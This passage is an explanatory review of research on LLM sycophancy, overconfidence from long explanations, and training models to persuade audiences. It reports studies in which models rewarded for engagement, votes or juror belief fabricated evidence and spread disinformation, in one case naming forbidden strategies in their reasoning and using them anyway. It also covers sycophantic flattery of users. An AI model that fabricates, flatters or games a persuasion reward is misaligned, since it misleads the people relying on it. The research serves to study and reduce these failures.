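### Long and confident explanations

People can be too confident in an answer even when it doesn't flatter anyone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people models' answers to difficult questions, with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers could also calculate each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

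One measure of discernment is how often a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Someone guessing would do so 50% of the time. Participants did so 59% to 60% of the time, while the models' own probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the models' explanations.

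In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw answers that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The longest answers had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were correct. They ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

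Long explanations may be convincing because people take length as a sign that the model has good reasons. Ease of processing is probably not the cause, since long explanations take more effort to read. Judging by length is often sensible with human experts, who usually have more to say about subjects they know, but it is less useful with a language model, which can write a long explanation for any answer.

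People were much less confident when an answer began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings for answers where the two happened to match. In those cases, people were better at judging which answers were correct.

However, it did not help them choose better answers. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments rejected a model's answer and picked another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the correct one and can't look it up.

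The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who expected the models' usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. This selection matters less for the finding about length, because people saw long and short explanations for the same questions.

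Other features of an answer may help readers more than length does. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's responses, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on incorrect ones. Polishing an answer could therefore make it harder to judge if it removes the contradictions that signal an error but leaves the error in place.

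### Three weeks of agreement

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but in the largest part of their study of relationships, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no model. Those with a model had 12 conversations about personal situations, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical support might do harm.

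People who used the sycophantic model felt more understood by it than users of the neutral model did, and this difference grew over the three weeks. They also became almost as willing to seek personal advice from the model as from friends and family. This gap in willingness was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). Their average satisfaction with their real-world social interactions was 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

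These effects are small. People who used the sycophantic model spent about as much time with others as people who used the neutral one, felt about as understood by them, and were no less humble about their own opinions. They did not clearly rate themselves more favourably than the average person, and their emotional wellbeing was similar. Of the four outcomes the researchers had named in advance as most important, only the preference for advice from AI differed clearly between the groups.

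Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because feeling effortlessly understood by a model raises the standard by which people judge their friends. A separate experiment with 592 people gives this some support. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They also felt less need to discuss it further (d = 0.26). In the three-week experiment, however, the explanation rests on a statistical analysis of ratings that the researchers did not vary separately.

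Three weeks may also be too short to reveal changes in friendships. The study can't show that sycophancy makes people use a model more, because participants had a schedule of conversations and received a bonus for completing it. Cheng and colleagues found that people intended to return to a sycophantic model, but measured this after a single encounter. The evidence for dependence is therefore mostly about preferences and intentions.

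### Do people want disagreement?

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain then tested how people responded to a model that put accuracy first.

Researchers tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to be accurate and independent, one given no special instructions, one told to be mildly sycophantic and one told to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. In one experiment, 200 people each discussed a topic, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. In another, 198 people used one of the versions to improve two complaint emails.

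People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although it had been instructed to be respectful. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version. But they rated neither sycophantic version higher than the ordinary one. People may dislike contradiction more than they enjoy extra flattery, or the ordinary version may already have been as agreeable as they wanted, since on one test it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time.

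The four groups differed less in their outcomes than in their ratings. They changed their opinions about equally often, and another language model graded their final emails as similar in quality. With only about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences. People who talked to the accurate version were more likely to become less sure of their opinions, which could be a benefit if they had been too sure before.

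Other experiments have found clearer harm. Naveed and Fain cite one in which sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. In another, sycophantic help made it harder for beginners to correct their misunderstandings of a technical task.

Many people choose a model that doesn't simply agree with them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to sycophantic, neutral and challenging models without knowing which was which, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance, but 45.4% chose one of the others. People who preferred the sycophantic model tended to say it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Each conversation had only three turns, so the choices reflect first impressions more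 than experience of the advice.

Users' comments are similarly divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who complained that ChatGPT never pushed back. One wrote that ChatGPT encourages people to distance themselves from friends who are trying to help. Others valued its support as an accessible form of therapy. People who write about a chatbot online may have stronger feelings than most users, so their comments are a poor guide to how common each view is.

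### How approval could feed back

These results suggest a feedback loop. People prefer agreeable answers, companies use those preferences to train models or decide which version to release, and the resulting models give more agreeable answers. If agreeable answers also serve people worse, a company could make its product less useful while its ratings improve.

Good evidence supports the preference, at least for short conversations. Whether the preferred answer is worse depends on the subject. An answer that endorses a false medical claim is worse, however kind it sounds. For personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do but did not track how their relationships fared. For the emails, nobody detected a difference.

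Experiments also provide evidence that training models on approval can make them more sycophantic. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the closest thing to a real case. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for satisfaction has probably already made widely used models more sycophantic, but they infer this from how companies train them and what people prefer.

The loop could also work without any training, if people return more often to the products that please them. In an invented example, 90% of the people using a candid assistant come back each week, compared with 92% of those using an agreeable one. After 26 weeks, about 6% of the candid assistant's original users remain, compared with about 11% of the agreeable one's. The experiments on intentions make such a difference plausible but don't measure it.

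A company can easily count how many people return, but it usually can't see whether someone apologised to a friend or should have. A test based on return visits would therefore favour the agreeable assistant even if its advice was worse. There also seems to be demand for less agreeable assistants, since 45% chose a neutral or challenging model. People who can choose between assistants may sort themselves by how much disagreement they want, which would give less protection to people who need criticism but don't want it than to people who value it.

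## What happens when models are trained to win an audience

Preference training usually rewards a model for answers that people rate as helpful. A company could instead reward it for making a sale, winning a vote, getting likes or changing someone's mind.

### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and posts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models this way, Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The title refers to an essay by Scott Alexander about competition that pushes everyone to give up something they value.

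The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 members, using a short biography for each. One sample biography describes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

The researchers used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate whichever version most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. In every task, they instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

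They then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task. The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, detected each kind of problem in the original models and in those trained with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
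| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The best-known result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The trained Qwen model won 57.5% of contests against the original, 7.5 points above a tie. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation rate fell to 5.53% with text feedback and 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning, although both trained versions also won slightly more than half of their contests against the original. Qwen's rate after training was still lower than Llama's.

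"Disinformation" here means that GPT-4o found a number in the trained model's text that wasn't in the source. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan and the model wrote 80. This error doesn't show any attempt to deceive, and the test misses falsehoods that contain no numbers.

El and Zou also report a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the two figures come from different models. Llama had the 4.9% gain, while the rise in disinformation came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4% in vote share in that run.

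The falsehoods explain little of the sales success. After text feedback, Llama won about six more sales contests per hundred, but only 0.3 more pitches per hundred contained misrepresentation. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation rate to 1.43% while leaving its sales almost unchanged. These results suggest that the falsehoods were mostly a side effect of training.

### How far a simulated audience can be trusted

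To see whether real people agreed with the simulated customers, El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products. Each pair had one description from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated customers.

This is good evidence that the sales training made descriptions more appealing to people. The researchers treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made many of them, so the result is less precise than their statistics imply. They didn't test campaign speeches, social media posts or the Qwen model in this way. Participants also didn't have to spend money or live with a product whose description had misled them.

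The results also depend on how the researchers described the simulated audience. They repeated the experiment with audience members defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. In this version, disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 77.4% with text feedback but fell by 11.9% with rejection fine-tuning. Populist language was the most consistent harmful change, increasing in both models with both audiences.

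### A prosecutor that invents evidence

Fabrication is easier to identify when a model has a fixed list of facts to use. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 1,221 cases from 1674 to 1913 from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A Qwen model acted as prosecutor and had three rounds to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. After each round, the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

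A neutral juror started with a belief in guilt of 0.5, and a stubborn one started at 0.1. Training the prosecutor increased the stubborn juror's average rise in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for a prosecutor with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Both trained prosecutors therefore raised this juror's belief in guilt to about 0.96 on average.

The prosecutors also fabricated more. With the stubborn juror, their invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor made up a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. The fabrication carried over to two tasks outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

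The reward favours fabrication because it depends only on what the juror believes. The researchers asked the prosecutor to be honest, but lying didn't reduce its reward. They also told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". That removed much of what Sperber and colleagues call epistemic vigilance, since the juror had no reason to doubt the prosecutor and no other source to consult.

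Suppose each piece of evidence is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if they are innocent. A juror who starts with a 0.1 probability of guilt has odds of 1 to 9. Three real pieces multiply the odds by 27, giving 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. Two invented pieces multiply them by another 9, giving 27 to 1, or 0.96. A juror who knew that the prosecutor would invent evidence in every case would give the last two pieces no weight. The experiment is therefore most informative about audiences that trust a speaker and can't check the claims.

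Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to see which of 42 strategies were associated with a larger rise in belief, controlling for differences between cases, models and instructions. False information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations, but logical appeal was also positively associated with a rise. A model rewarded only for raising belief can earn that reward with either a sound argument or an invented witness, so training can reinforce either.

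Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. The researchers asked the models whether the evidence supported claims the models had invented. The models often accepted these claims as true, and did so more often when asked in the middle of the trial. As training went on, the inventions became easier to identify, but the models became worse at identifying any given set of them. The answers given during the trial are harder to interpret, because a model could also defend a false claim as part of playing the prosecutor.

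### Safeguards for persuasion training

Wei and colleagues first tried listing the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prosecutor's instructions. They also trained some models on example games that contained no forbidden strategies. Both measures helped at first, but the benefit faded as they kept training the models to be believed. In some games, the model listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning but still used them in its speech to the juror.

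Changing the reward worked better. The researchers kept the instructions and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden strategy a model used in a game. This reduced the number of forbidden strategies per game by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger one. But the amount by which the juror's belief rose increased by only about a quarter during this training, compared with about three-quarters for the smaller model when nothing was forbidden.

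The best results came from combining the instructions and penalties with earlier training on clean games written by GPT-5.4-mini. Forbidden strategies fell by 72.1% and 60.5%, and the rise in belief grew by 31.0% and 48.5%. The penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps partly because a game with six fabricated claims received the same penalty for fabrication as a game with one.

After being trained to detect fabrication, the models became almost perfect at spotting invented claims when asked, but they used about as many forbidden strategies as before.

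The same model played the juror, set the penalties and counted the forbidden strategies, so some of the improvement could come from misleading speeches it missed. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts, but they checked only 30 games, none from the models trained for belief alone. The permitted strategies included appeals to fear, guilt and anger, so these safeguards did not discourage emotional manipulation.

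### Persuasion and accuracy with real people

People are probably harder to persuade than the simulated juror. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the conversations changed opinions by 9.4 points on average, and the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions changed them by 15.9. The juror's belief rose by the equivalent of 86 points, though its only information about the case came from the prosecutor and a short summary.

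To train for persuasion, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the proportion of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. By contrast, training the same models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations increased accuracy by 4.89 percentage points but did not clearly increase persuasion.

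The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy was larger elsewhere. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0%, or about one, were inaccurate.

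The inaccurate claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, more inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model can also persuade people without making false claims, as the accurate conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs show.

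The amount of evidence available may help explain why this differs from the jury experiment, where fabrication was associated with larger changes in belief. The prosecutor had a short list of evidence and a juror who wanted decisive proof, so it could easily run out of true claims. A model arguing about a familiar political issue has far more facts available. Its falsehoods may appear because it makes so many claims that some are wrong.

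### Emotion or a large number of facts?

Experiments with people mostly suggest that models persuade better by giving information than by appealing to emotion or group loyalty. We would expect the opposite if training on an audience's reactions favoured the same qualities as sharing does. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective instruction, to use facts and evidence, changed opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which connects an issue to the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction.

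Conditions that produced more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per claim. Ease of processing probably doesn't explain this, or why long explanations made people more confident in models' answers.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. After coaching, the debaters did as well as a model limited to human length and speed (difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

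That fits the idea that models persuade by supplying a lot of information quickly, but a shorter reply also leaves less room for emotion. The researchers had told the models to argue with information, so the experiment can't compare facts with emotional appeals. None of the eight instructions in the earlier study specifically called for outrage or attacks on a rival group.

Models can write emotional, group-confirming content. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models for propaganda, and the models often used name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear and flag-waving. Telling GPT-4o not to produce propaganda made little difference when the user then asked for it, but further training greatly reduced how much Llama 3.1 produced. The study did not measure how the propaganda affected readers.

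The best evidence that training can favour group appeal comes from the campaign speeches. About a quarter of the speeches from the original Qwen and Llama models already contained populist language, and training increased that share. In one example, the original speech described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, and the trained versions added an attack on "the radical progressive left".

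This result may differ from that of the political conversations because El and Zou rewarded models for winning votes, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policies. Outrage has a clearer effect on what people share than on what they believe, so group appeals could win votes or likes without making claims more convincing. None of these studies trained a model on what real people choose to share, which would be a more direct test.
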